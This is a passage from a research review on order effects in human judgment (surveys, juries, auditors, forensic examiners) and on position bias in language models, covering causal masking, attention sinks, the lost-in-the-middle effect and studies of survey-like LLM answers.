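For question order, the balanced average may not be the figure a researcher wants. In the 1947 experiment, support was 23.2% for spending by unions and 13.3% for spending by businesses when each question came first, a difference of about 10 points. Averaged over both orders, support was 19.8% and 18.5%, a difference of about 1 point. Someone who saw only the balanced averages would conclude that Americans hardly distinguished between the two. To learn what people say without the influence of the other question,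 a researcher should use only the answers given when each question came first, which leaves out half the sample for each question.

Comparisons between groups are often more robust than the percentages themselves. Stark and colleagues compared countries' results when a question came first with their results when it came second. The correlations for the four questions were between 0.91 and 0.99, so countries with high support in one order also had high support in the other. However, Kalton and Schuman warn that other changes to a question sometimes alter the relationships between answers, so researchers should check whether those relationships hold instead of assuming they do.

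Balancing does not correct any individual's answer, because each respondent still sees only one order and the answer may be the result of that order. The difference between the group averages gives a minimum for the share of people affected. Support for admitting Communist reporters differed by 36 points in 1948, so at least 36% of respondents would have answered differently in the other order. The true share could be higher, because opposite changes cancel out, and the data do not show who these people were.

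One alternative is to include order in the statistical analysis. In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) developed a method that asks each person only some of the questions and predicts their other answers. They found that accounting for order effects can improve the predictions. But such a correction is estimated from other people's responses and depends on the model being right.

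Smith proposed a more direct approach in which each person answers the same two questions twice. Some people would get the same order both times, either AB or BA, and others would get one order and then the other. The first group would show how often answers change for reasons other than order, and any additional changes in the second group would be due to order. However, people may remember their first answers and repeat them, which a language model in a fresh session cannot do.

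## Experiments on people who weigh evidence piece by piece

Survey experiments change the order of questions or answer options. Psychologists have also run experiments that keep the question the same and change only the order of the evidence. The task in these experiments is closer to what a monitor does when it reads a log.

### First impressions

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read 34 people six words describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured someone whose problems hindered his abilities. This is a primacy effect. "Impulsive" and "critical" also tended to sound like merits after "intelligent" and like faults after "envious".

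Asch concluded that the first words set a direction and that people interpret the later words to fit it. In another experiment, he presented the first three words as a description of one person and the last three as a description of someone else. He then told the listeners that all six described the same person. Of the 52 listeners, 32 had difficulty forming an impression, mostly because the two halves seemed to contradict each other. Only 9 of the 24 people who heard the six words as one description from the start had difficulty.

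A later word can sometimes outweigh earlier ones. When Asch ended a list of favourable words with "evasive", some listeners ignored it, but others reported that it had overturned their whole impression. Later research suggests that the primacy effect is real but modest. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of replications, lists a study that found a small primacy effect but no support for a pragmatic explanation, in which listeners infer something from a speaker's choice of order.

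Asch thought that a late word changes its meaning. The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed instead that people pay less attention to each successive item, so a late word keeps its meaning but counts for less. Forgetting seems to explain less, because people can remember all the evidence and still give it the wrong weight. *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000) cites 1963 work by Anderson and Hubert showing that people's beliefs were largely independent of which items they could recall.

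Anderson had also found the opposite order effect. In 1959 he gave people prosecution and defence evidence in different orders and asked for successive judgments, and the later evidence counted for more. One difference from Asch's experiment is when people had to answer. People revise and state a step-by-step judgment after each item, but state an end-of-sequence judgment only once, after all the items. According to *Number averaging behavior*, researchers can generally expect primacy only with a single final response, and other ways of asking produce recency or no effect.

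### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain both results with a single model, which they published in full in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person treats the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item. Let S(k) be the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let s(k) be the strength of item k, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). For evidence that people judge as for or against a hypothesis, the rule is

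S(k) = S(k−1) + a·S(k−1)·s(k) when s(k) is negative, and

S(k) = S(k−1) + b·(1 − S(k−1))·s(k) when s(k) is positive.

The constants a and b measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Negative evidence lowers a belief in proportion to its current strength, and positive evidence raises it in proportion to the remaining doubt. The same negative evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, which Hogarth and Einhorn called a contrast effect.

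Suppose that a and b both equal 1, the starting belief is 0.5, and the two items have strengths of +0.4 and −0.4.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Negative, then positive | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

In the first row, the positive item removes 40% of the doubt, which raises the belief by 0.2 to 0.7. The negative item then removes 40% of that belief, which lowers it by 0.28. In both rows, the final belief leans toward the last item, which is a recency effect. Each item shifts the belief by 3.7 decibans when it comes first and 5.1 when it comes second. Under Bayes' rule, two independent items of equal and opposite weight would leave the belief at 0.5 in either order.

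A little algebra shows how general this is. If the positive item has strength p and the negative item has strength −n, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by

a × b × p × n,

which in the example is 0.16. The starting belief drops out. The model therefore predicts recency for any mixed pair, as long as the person responds to both kinds of evidence, and a larger effect when the items are stronger.

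In the model, the order of consistent evidence does not affect the final belief. Two negative items of strengths −m and −n multiply the belief by (1 − a·m) and (1 − a·n), and the product is the same in either order. Two positive items of strengths m and n multiply the doubt by the same factors. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) summarises the model as predicting strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information.

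Wang and colleagues object that the model leaves the constants a and b unexplained. It attributes them to individual differences without specifying where those differences come from, so researchers can more easily fit the constants to a result afterward than predict them.

### Response mode, length and complexity

The formula describes people who update after every item. Someone who answers only at the end could instead anchor on the first information and make one adjustment for the rest. If that adjustment is too small, the result is primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this in short, simple tasks. They expected people in complex tasks to update as they went along, even when nobody asked for a running judgment, because holding all the evidence in mind for a single adjustment takes too much effort. This gives the following predictions for mixed evidence.

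| Series and response mode | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, step-by-step | Recency | Recency |
| Short series, end-of-sequence | Primacy | Recency |
| Long series, either mode | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

A task is simple when each piece of evidence is a single item and the subject is reasonably familiar, and complex when there is a lot of information or the material is unfamiliar. A short series has up to about a dozen items.

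The last row needs an extra assumption, because the formula alone implies extreme recency in a long series. With the numbers in the example, each new item multiplies the influence of all earlier items by 0.6. Changing one item from +0.4 to −0.4 lowers the final belief by 40 percentage points if that item comes last, by about 3 points if five more items follow, and by about a quarter of a point if ten follow. The final belief of a person who followed the formula through 200 items would depend almost entirely on the last ten. Hogarth and Einhorn assumed that people become less sensitive to new evidence as a long series goes on, which preserves the influence of early items.

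### Auditors and other professionals

Auditors were well suited to these experiments because they collect evidence about a company's accounts one piece at a time. In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) ran four experiments using detailed audit scenarios, with 251 experienced auditors in total. When the evidence was mixed, it consisted of two or four items.

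| Experiment | Evidence | Did order matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All positive | No |
| 2 | All negative | No |
| 3 | Mixed | Only in step-by-step judgments |
| 4 | Mixed | In both response modes |

The researchers concluded that these results support the model. The contrast between mixed and consistent evidence and the recency in step-by-step judgments do support it. The end-of-sequence result in the third experiment fits less well, because the model predicts recency in both modes if the scenarios count as complex.

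A later study found order effects where Hogarth and Einhorn's model rules them out. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993), each person judged several pairs of items, and recency grew with the difference in strength between the two items, even when both pointed the same way. Averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose people move halfway from their current belief to the value each item suggests. From 0.5, items of 0.9 and then 0.6 lead to a belief of 0.65, while the reverse order leads to 0.725, although both items are favourable. Hogarth and Einhorn had a similar version of their model, but meant it for tasks in which people estimate a quantity.

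Professional experience does not reliably protect people from order effects. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that the order of evidence on ambiguous tax questions influenced experienced professionals, while the client's preference did not. Inexperienced professionals were influenced by the client's preference but not by order. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* tested whether academics and students would stick with the result of a small first study when a larger one contradicted it. Both groups gave more weight to whichever study came last, contrary to the preregistered prediction of primacy.

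Evidence on whether training removes order effects is contradictory. Wang and colleagues had 140 students play the commanding officer of a naval ship and rate, from 0 to 100, the chance that an aircraft was friendly. Each student saw two clues, the aircraft's route and its response to a warning. Before training, the average final rating was 41.9 when the favourable clue came first and 50.8 when it came last. After 108 practice trials, in which students could learn the aircraft's true identity, the difference had disappeared.

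The researchers' explanation was that experience makes people more confident in their beliefs and less likely to overreact to the latest clue. However, *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments with a very similar aircraft task, and their results generally agreed with Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. The 1993 study by Tubbs and his co-authors also found recency in people trained in the task and in assessing the evidence.

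Reviews of the wider literature give the model limited support. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, found mixed results. They noted that most studies examined one factor at a time, which makes it hard to learn how factors such as response mode and experience combine. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis concerned with intelligence analysts, concludes that its results undermine key assumptions of the model. It identifies the volume and type of information, reliance on recall, and accountability as likely influences on order effects.

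### A trial judged in two ways

Courts have to give one side the last word. In the United Kingdom, a defendant may make final representations before the verdict, whereas in American federal trials the prosecution can answer the defence's closing argument. Some studies of mock jurors have found that earlier evidence has more influence (primacy), and others that later evidence does (recency). In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) tested whether these conflicting results could be explained by response mode, meaning whether people give a judgment after each piece of evidence or only at the end.

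The researchers wrote a summary of a criminal case loosely based on the case of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman convicted of murdering her two sons. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003. Four pieces of evidence in the summary favoured the prosecution and four favoured the defence. In Study 1, 159 people read one side's evidence and then the other's. The step-by-step group estimated the probability of guilt after each piece, and the end-of-sequence group estimated it after each set of four.

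In the step-by-step group, the average final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence evidence did, a difference of about 3.4 decibans. The order of the evidence also changed the verdicts. In the end-of-sequence group, order had no significant effect on either the probabilities or the verdicts.

In Study 2, people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and then the other side's four pieces together. Among the 93 people in the analysis, the average probability of guilt was 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, but the difference was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado concluded that recency comes from judging the latest evidence piece by piece, and not merely from its position. But the sample is too small to rule out a weaker recency effect. The reported test result is compatible with anything from about 15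 points of recency to 4 points in the opposite direction.

The end-of-sequence result in Study 1 contradicts what Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts for complex tasks. The case is complex by their definition, so people in both groups should have updated as they read and shown recency. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that the case may not have been demanding enough to make people update this way. But if the case counts as simple, the model predicts primacy in the end-of-sequence group, which did not appear either.

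### The story model

Qiao and Lagnado favor an explanation based on the story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed for jurors. According to this model, jurors use the evidence to build a causal account of what happened and choose a verdict that fits it. In a case of infant death, one story might begin with an illness and another with an assault. A medical finding matters because of where it fits in a story, so a juror who waits until the end to judge can put it in the right place no matter when it arrived. Judging after every item instead encourages jurors to adjust a number, as in the belief-adjustment model.

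The story model also allows for order effects that depend on how easily jurors can build a story from the evidence. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors reached stronger and more confident decisions when lawyers presented evidence in the order of the story than when they arranged it by legal issue. Swapping the whole prosecution case with the whole defence case leaves both stories intact, but scattering the events within each case could make the stories harder to build. An experiment that swaps whole cases may therefore miss an effect that would appear if individual pieces of evidence were shuffled.

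Qiao and Lagnado did not ask people to explain their reasoning, so their evidence for the story model is indirect. Other experiments, including the fourth auditor experiment, have found recency in end-of-sequence judgments. A search for a coherent account could also produce either effect. Engel, Glöckner and Timme point out in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that a tentative early interpretation could influence how people interpret later evidence, producing primacy, or the last piece could resolve the whole case, producing recency.

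Qiao and Lagnado also checked people's judgments against Bayes' rule. At each stage they asked how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not, then combined the answers with the person's previous probability of guilt to predict the new one. The step-by-step group was the one with the order effect, but its stated probabilities did not differ significantly from these predictions at any stage.

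These two findings can both be true. The calculation used each person's own estimate of how strong the evidence was, which may have depended on what the person had already read, much as the meaning of "critical" depended on what Asch's listeners had already heard. Small errors at each stage could also have added up. So a judge can update consistently on its own stated likelihoods and still be sensitive to order.

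The end-of-sequence group's final judgments, by contrast, did not depend on order, but they did not follow from the likelihoods the group had stated. When the defence evidence came last, the group's average probability of guilt was 0.50, while its own answers implied 0.63. People in this group may have left some evidence out of their story or found it hard to estimate likelihoods for four pieces at once.

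### How an early judgment affects later ones

Asking people for an initial judgment can influence their later judgments. Bergus and colleagues found a recency effect in a 1998 study of physicians and again in 2002, in a medical diagnosis task that asked people for an initial judgment. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham returned to this task in 2018 and found no order effect. They attributed this partly to presenting the information differently, and also suggested that the initial judgment in the 2002 study might have served as an anchor.

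Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested how the order of evidence affects judgments, using summaries of real cases. Their participants were judges, prosecutors, attorneys and people without legal training. Order changed the judgments in all the groups. People also judged a piece of evidence more extremely if they had just rated an opposing piece than if they had only read it. The study found no sign that the legal professionals were less prone to either bias.

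This could help to explain why Qiao and Lagnado found recency only when people rated the latest evidence piece by piece. But early judgments can make people slower to change their minds. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Yearsley and Pothos in which people who gave more intermediate judgments about a suspect's guilt were less likely to depart from their initial belief. They also review research in which people who had reached a tentative verdict tended to interpret new evidence in its favour. So step-by-step judgment can exaggerate the contrast between opposing items in one experiment and entrench the first opinion in another.

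### Fixing the order in forensic laboratories

Some forensic scientists have responded by controlling the order in which examiners see evidence. Suppose an examiner has a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene and a clear one from a suspect. If she studies the suspect's print first, she may start to see its features in the smudge and then count them as evidence of a match, which is circular. A procedure called linear sequential unmasking requires her to analyse and document the crime-scene print before she sees the suspect's. She gets any other relevant information that could bias her as late as possible, and only if she needs it.

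An earlier letter, *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that DNA laboratories have a case manager decide what to test and keep the analyst who interprets the results from seeing information irrelevant to that task. The later proposal, *Context Management Toolbox*, also requires examiners to state how confident they are in their first analysis and limits the changes they can make after seeing the reference material. Examiners have more freedom to reconsider features they marked as doubtful than those they were certain about.

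The procedure does not remove order effects, and the examiner's first judgment may still be hard to change. But she makes that judgment before seeing the suspect's print, and her notes show what she changed afterwards.

The evidence for controlling the order in which analysts receive information is partly indirect. Experiments show that biasing information, and the order in which analysts receive relevant information, can change their decisions. This is a good reason to control the order, but the experiments do not measure how many wrong identifications the procedure prevents. To measure that, researchers would have to give analysts cases with known answers and compare the errors of those who follow the procedure with those of analysts who do not.

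One of the procedure's developers objects in *Commentary on Lockhart JJ, Satya-Murti S. Diagnosing Crime and Diagnosing Disease* that Lockhart and Satya-Murti wrongly equated it with blinding. Examiners are blind to the reference sample only until they have analysed the trace, and the procedure also specifies the order of the comparison. Unlike with permanent blinding, examiners eventually see the biasing information, which can still affect their final opinion. Someone also has to decide in advance what information is relevant and when the examiner should see it. An expanded version of the procedure ranks information by its objectivity, relevance and power to bias.

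### Short tasks and long records

Most of these experiments used between two and eight items. Qiao and Lagnado's took nine minutes, and they acknowledge that a short series may not represent a real criminal case with extensive evidence. An AI agent's session log can contain thousands of entries, so the human results alone do not show whether recency would grow over a series that long, level off, or turn into primacy, as Hogarth and Einhorn expected. Researchers have since tried the same manipulations on language models.

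Short tasks also make the evidence easy to find. Someone who reads eight labelled items is unlikely to miss one, so an order effect in these experiments mostly reflects how much weight the person gives each item. In a long record, a reader first has to notice the few entries that matter among many that favour neither side. A person may also have to remember those entries for days, whereas a model can have the whole text in its context window.

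Qiao and Lagnado presented all the evidence for one side before all the evidence for the other, but real records usually mix the two. In the belief-adjustment formula with a and b equal to 1, eight items of strength 0.133, four on each side, reproduce the 19-point gap that Qiao and Lagnado found in step-by-step judgments when the items are grouped by side. If the same items alternate between sides, the formula predicts a gap of only about 5 points between starting with one side and starting with the other. Experiments that group evidence by side may therefore overstate the order effect in a mixed record.

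Finally, most of these tasks, like the survey questions, have no correct answer, so the experiments usually cannot show which order led to the better judgment.

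## Mathematical and mechanistic analysis of language models

Even when a language model has the whole text in its context window, the order of the evidence can affect its answer because of how the model combines tokens. Researchers have studied this process mathematically, measured it inside trained models, and disabled parts of models to see what changes.

### Attention, the causal mask and positional encoding

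A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Most current models are transformers, whose layers pass information between tokens by a calculation called attention. To update a token, a layer computes a query vector from it and compares this with a key vector from each token it may draw on. A closer match gives a higher score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

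weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all available tokens.

The layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. It adds the result to the token's existing vector through a residual connection, so the token keeps its earlier content. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector.

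The causal mask sets the attention weight of every later token to zero, so information flows only forwards. Developers train the model to predict each token from the ones before it, and without the mask it could copy the answer. If a model with a causal mask reads Asch's list of words, its vector for "critical" can reflect the words before it but not the words after it. Only the vectors for later tokens can combine information from both.

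Without positional encoding, attention scores depend only on what the tokens contain, apart from the effect of the mask. One encoding method, ALiBi, subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Another, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score also depends on how far apart they are.

### How the mask favours early tokens

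Suppose a text has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to every token available to it, including itself. Leave out residual connections for now. After one layer, the first token is unchanged, the second is half first and half second, and the third is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer, the third token again averages three vectors, but two of these are now mixtures:

1/3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1/3 × (1/2, 1/2, 0) + 1/3 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (11/18, 5/18, 2/18).

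After two layers, the first token's content makes up 61% of the last token's vector and the last token's own content only 11%, although neither was given more weight. The first token's content reaches that vector directly and through both of the other tokens, while the last token's content has only one route. A third layer raises the first token's share to 79%.

The imbalance is much larger in a long text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a formula for the same equal-attention model. With two layers, the first tenth of a long text contributes 33% of the last token's vector, and the last tenth 0.5%.

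Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the attention weights need not be equal. In their theorem, as the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every token's content approaches 100%. The share of a later token at position j is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

after t layers, where C and ε are positive constants. The first token draws only on itself, so its content never gets diluted. Every other token takes in some of the first token's content at each layer, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero.

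The proof assumes an attention-only network with one head per layer and no residual connections or positional encoding. It also assumes that the query and key matrices are bounded, as is the accumulated product of the value matrices. The theorem describes what happens with unlimited depth, whereas real models have a few dozen layers. The speed of the collapse depends on how small the attention weights can get, so the theorem does not show how strong the bias is in any actual model.

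Distance penalties pull the other way. With ALiBi, Wu and colleagues found that the most influential token is roughly

t ÷ (e^m − 1)

positions back, where m is the penalty per token of distance. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.5, that is about 37 tokens. Doubling the depth moves the peak back to 74 tokens, and doubling the penalty instead brings it forward to 14. These figures are approximate, because the underlying result holds only up to constant factors. RoPE has a similar but weaker effect, according to an analysis that considers only the part of the encoding that rotates most slowly.

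The researchers also trained small networks to find the matching item in a list of eight, with the correct item equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks were more biased towards early items, and both ALiBi and RoPE reduced this bias.

### Residual connections and the U-shape

Residual connections help explain why large trained models do not collapse onto the first token. In the three-token example, suppose each layer keeps half of a token's vector and takes the other half from attention.

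| Model | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Half residual, two layers | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Half residual, ten layers | 90% | 8% | 2% |

With two layers, the middle token now has the smallest share, which gives a U-shape. With ten layers, the first token dominates again. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that the outcome depends on the total amount of mixing by attention across all layers. The first token takes over if this total grows without limit as layers are added, but later tokens keep some influence if it stays finite.

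They then measured the balance between attention and residual content in each layer of ten trained models and used it to predict how much each input token influences the next prediction. The distance between the predicted and measured profiles ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they put all their influence at opposite ends of the text. It averaged 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mixture, and 0.09 with the measured balance. Using the measured balance made the predictions much more accurate, but it comes from trained models, so the result does not isolate what the architecture does before training.

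In Chowdhury's experiment, a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights already had a U-shaped influence profile, and removing RoPE hardly changed it. The U-shape remained after ordinary training, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points grew from about 100 to about 1,000.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, estimated how much each position contributes to next-word predictions at each layer. Recency bias grew steadily with depth, while primacy bias was slight and shrank. This shows that a mathematical tendency towards early tokens need not dominate a trained model's predictions. It does not refute the theorems, because the study used short texts and a different measure of influence.

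### Attention sinks

Trained models often give a large share of their attention to the first token, called an attention sink, even when it carries little meaning. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the causal mask, because only the first token can pass information to every other token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn this pattern because it keeps them from mixing information across tokens too much.

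An attention sink can receive most of a head's attention and still add little to the vector the head updates, because the sink's value vector is usually small, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) observed. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 20% to a log entry whose value vector has length 1. The first token adds a vector of length 0.08 and the log entry adds one of length 0.2, so the first token contributes less than half as much despite receiving four times the attention. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes the general argument that attention to tokens with small values leaves the updated vector nearly unchanged.

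A token's share of attention is therefore not its weight in a judgment. Its total influence on the output isn't either, because the measures used by Chowdhury and by Herasimchyk and colleagues show how strongly a small change in a token would move the prediction, but not whether the token counts for or against a hypothesis. Finding the weight of a log entry still takes an experiment like that of Igoe and colleagues.

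Attention sinks may nevertheless contribute to primacy. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) disrupted the sinks in small models trained to recall lists. This removed the primacy effect and made the models worse at recalling whole lists, but did not affect their recall of the last few items. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent work arguing that a sink can hold information about the whole input, and that this information affects the output.

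### The role of training data

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang mainly wanted to test whether the training task produces the U-shape. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last one to seven items did best on the most recent ones. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall was U-shaped. The Llama model recalled nearly everything, but started from both ends of the list.

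The architecture mattered too. On the whole-list task, a recurrent network, which also reads the text in order, showed strong primacy, but T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not.

Wu and colleagues got a U-shape in a similar way, by training small networks on lists in which the correct item was always first or last. The U-shape appeared only when the networks had positional encoding. A network with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last.

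Training can also reverse a bias. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) studies retrievers, which convert documents into vectors so that a search system can match them to a query. The researchers trained eight models on about 41,000 examples each, with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of the document. All eight came to favour the position used in training, even when they had initially favoured another. Spreading the passages evenly across positions reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%. After training on early passages, GPT-2-medium scored 59% lower at its worst position than at its best, compared with 8% lower after balanced training.

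Retrievers do not weigh evidence or give verdicts, so the same treatment might not work on a judge. However, these results show that an architecture does not permanently set the direction of the bias.

### An impossibility claim

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) claim to prove that primacy is unavoidable in models with a causal mask. They assume that attention weights are never negative, that at least one token draws on an earlier one, and that the model's output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

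The last assumption is nearly the same as the main theorem's conclusion. If the output depends on position, then rearranging the tokens must change it for some input, and the theorem proves only that. The mask alone does not force an order effect, because one layer of equal attention satisfies the first two assumptions but gives each of the three tokens in the example a share of one third in any order.

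The theorem also does not establish whether a model favours the beginning or the end of a text. The paper defines primacy bias as any difference between the answers to a text and to its reversal, so a model that favours the end would also meet the definition. The argument that early tokens have an advantage depends on a lemma that they always receive more total attention. The lemma's proof assumes that later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared, which the paper's stated assumptions do not require.

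In a three-token counterexample, the first token can attend only to itself. The second gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the first, and the third gives 80% to the second and 10% each to the first and itself. The first token therefore receives a total attention of 1.2, while the second receives 1.7.

The paper also warns that averaging a model's answers over every possible order, which removes the order effect exactly, requires n! runs for n items, or about 3.6 million for ten. A judge that compares two answers, however, needs only two runs. For longer lists, the paper's formula implies that averaging over 2,500 random orders brings the expected error down to one percentage point even in the worst case. If the effects of position add up, a Latin square removes them with as many orders as there are items. The result also does not cover models without a strict causal mask, such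 as the modified model in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which lets documents attend to each other in both directions.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence of position bias in models' actual answers comes from a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document was near the beginning or the end, and the researchers described the information in between as "lost in the middle". Later studies disagreed about whether the effect was real.

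Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that the disagreement may come from how much of the context window the text fills. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put the relevant passage first, in the middle or last, and filled between 6% and 100% of the window with irrelevant text.

The dip in the middle was strongest when the input filled up to half the context window. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for those at the end held up. When the window was full, accuracy was generally higher the closer the passage was to the end. This could explain why studies with inputs of up to 6,000 tokens found the dip and one with about 100,000 did not. A test on short logs may therefore be misleading about which entries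 a model will miss in long ones.

Each passage came with two questions, one about a stated fact, such as whether John's kitchen has a marble floor, and one that required an inference from it, such as whether Ethan, who is in John's kitchen, is in a room with a marble floor. Depending on the model, the inference was correct in 72 to 82% of cases where the factual answer was correct, compared with 35 to 52% where it was wrong. Among cases with a correct factual answer, position made much less difference to the inference, and for some models almost none.

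This suggests that most of the position bias in these tasks came from the models failing to find the relevant information. But the passages contained no conflicting evidence, so the tests could not detect errors in how the models weighed evidence.

### Different models, different biases

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested for position effects using prompts without meaning. Each prompt repeated one token several times among random tokens and ended with that token again. The researchers then measured how much probability the model gave to each token that had followed an earlier occurrence. They averaged over 5,000 random prompts, so only position could produce a systematic difference. Mistral-7B favoured tokens that followed later occurrences, and Falcon-Mamba favoured those that followed earlier ones. Gemma-2-9B's preference moved from the middle towards the end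 as the number of repetitions grew.

Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead updates a running summary of the text. Across four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models, no pattern of bias consistently distinguished the two groups. Attention therefore cannot be the only source of position bias, although all seven models process text in order.

The researchers also disabled parts of the models. In transformers, they targeted induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In 13 of 16 comparisons, disabling these heads reduced the probability of the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did. The differences were tiny, at most about 0.02 percentage points, because the tokens were random and already had low probabilities.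 In the state-space models, removing the 5 to 10% of internal channels most involved in this kind of copying had a similar effect. These experiments identify components that models use to retrieve earlier material, but do not explain why one model favours the beginning and another the end.

Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared two models on 2,000 questions in each of five languages, placing one relevant text among several irrelevant ones. The table shows accuracy when the prompt gave no hints about relevance.

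| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, relevant text first | Qwen2.5-7B, last | Llama3-8B, first | Llama3-8B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2% | 95.6% | 95.1% | 93.0% |
| Russian | 93.4% | 93.9% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| German | 64.4% | 64.9% | 71.9% | 64.6% |
| Hindi | 61.9% | 64.3% | 72.9% | 64.4% |
| Vietnamese | 71.3% | 70.0% | 73.7% | 65.6% |

Llama did better with early texts in every language. Qwen did better with late texts in four languages, and the researchers conclude that it favours them, but in three of the four the difference was half a point or less, which could be chance. Qwen's preference was clearer when the figures included prompts with relevance scores, some of them misleading. The safer conclusion is that Llama's strong primacy effect does not extend to Qwen, although both models are transformers with a causal mask.

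Newer models may have much less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models up to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions and on questions about several documents. The bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, showed almost none, possibly because they can restate the relevant facts in their reasoning, which puts those facts close to the answer wherever they were in the input. Restating a fact would help if the model had overlooked it, but might only repeat the mistake if the model had misjudged its importance.

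## Experiments in which models choose, answer and compare

People often give language models tasks that look like survey items, with options to choose from, questions to answer or two texts to compare. Researchers can adapt split-ballot experiments to these tasks with few changes, or give one model the same item in both orders.

### The first survey experiments on models

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed questions from a Pew Research survey panel in five ways that affect people's answers, such as reversing the options. They also made three kinds of changes that people cope with easily, such as typos and scrambled letters. This gave 2,578 pairs of questions, including 271 that differed in the order of the options. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times.

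No model reproduced the human pattern for all five changes. Llama-2-70B came closest, but typos or scrambled letters also shifted its answers significantly for three of the five types of question, so a shift in the same direction as people's may have a different cause. Changes in a question affect people less when they are confident of their opinions, whereas the models' answers were unlikely to shift significantly on questions where they were uncertain.

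Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The models tended to choose the option labelled "A", whatever answer it stood for. People who read a list favour the option at the top, but these models favoured "A" even when the researchers moved it elsewhere in the list. An option's letter and its position are therefore separate influences, and researchers cannot distinguish their effects if they always put "A" first.

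The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. For models without instruction training, the averaged answers were close to an even split on every question. Census respondents divide almost evenly between male and female, but most say they have not given birth in the past 12 months. The models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions. A model that ignored the question and chose "A" 80% of the time would also produce an even split. With two options, each answer would get 80% in one order and 20% in the other, which averages to 50%.

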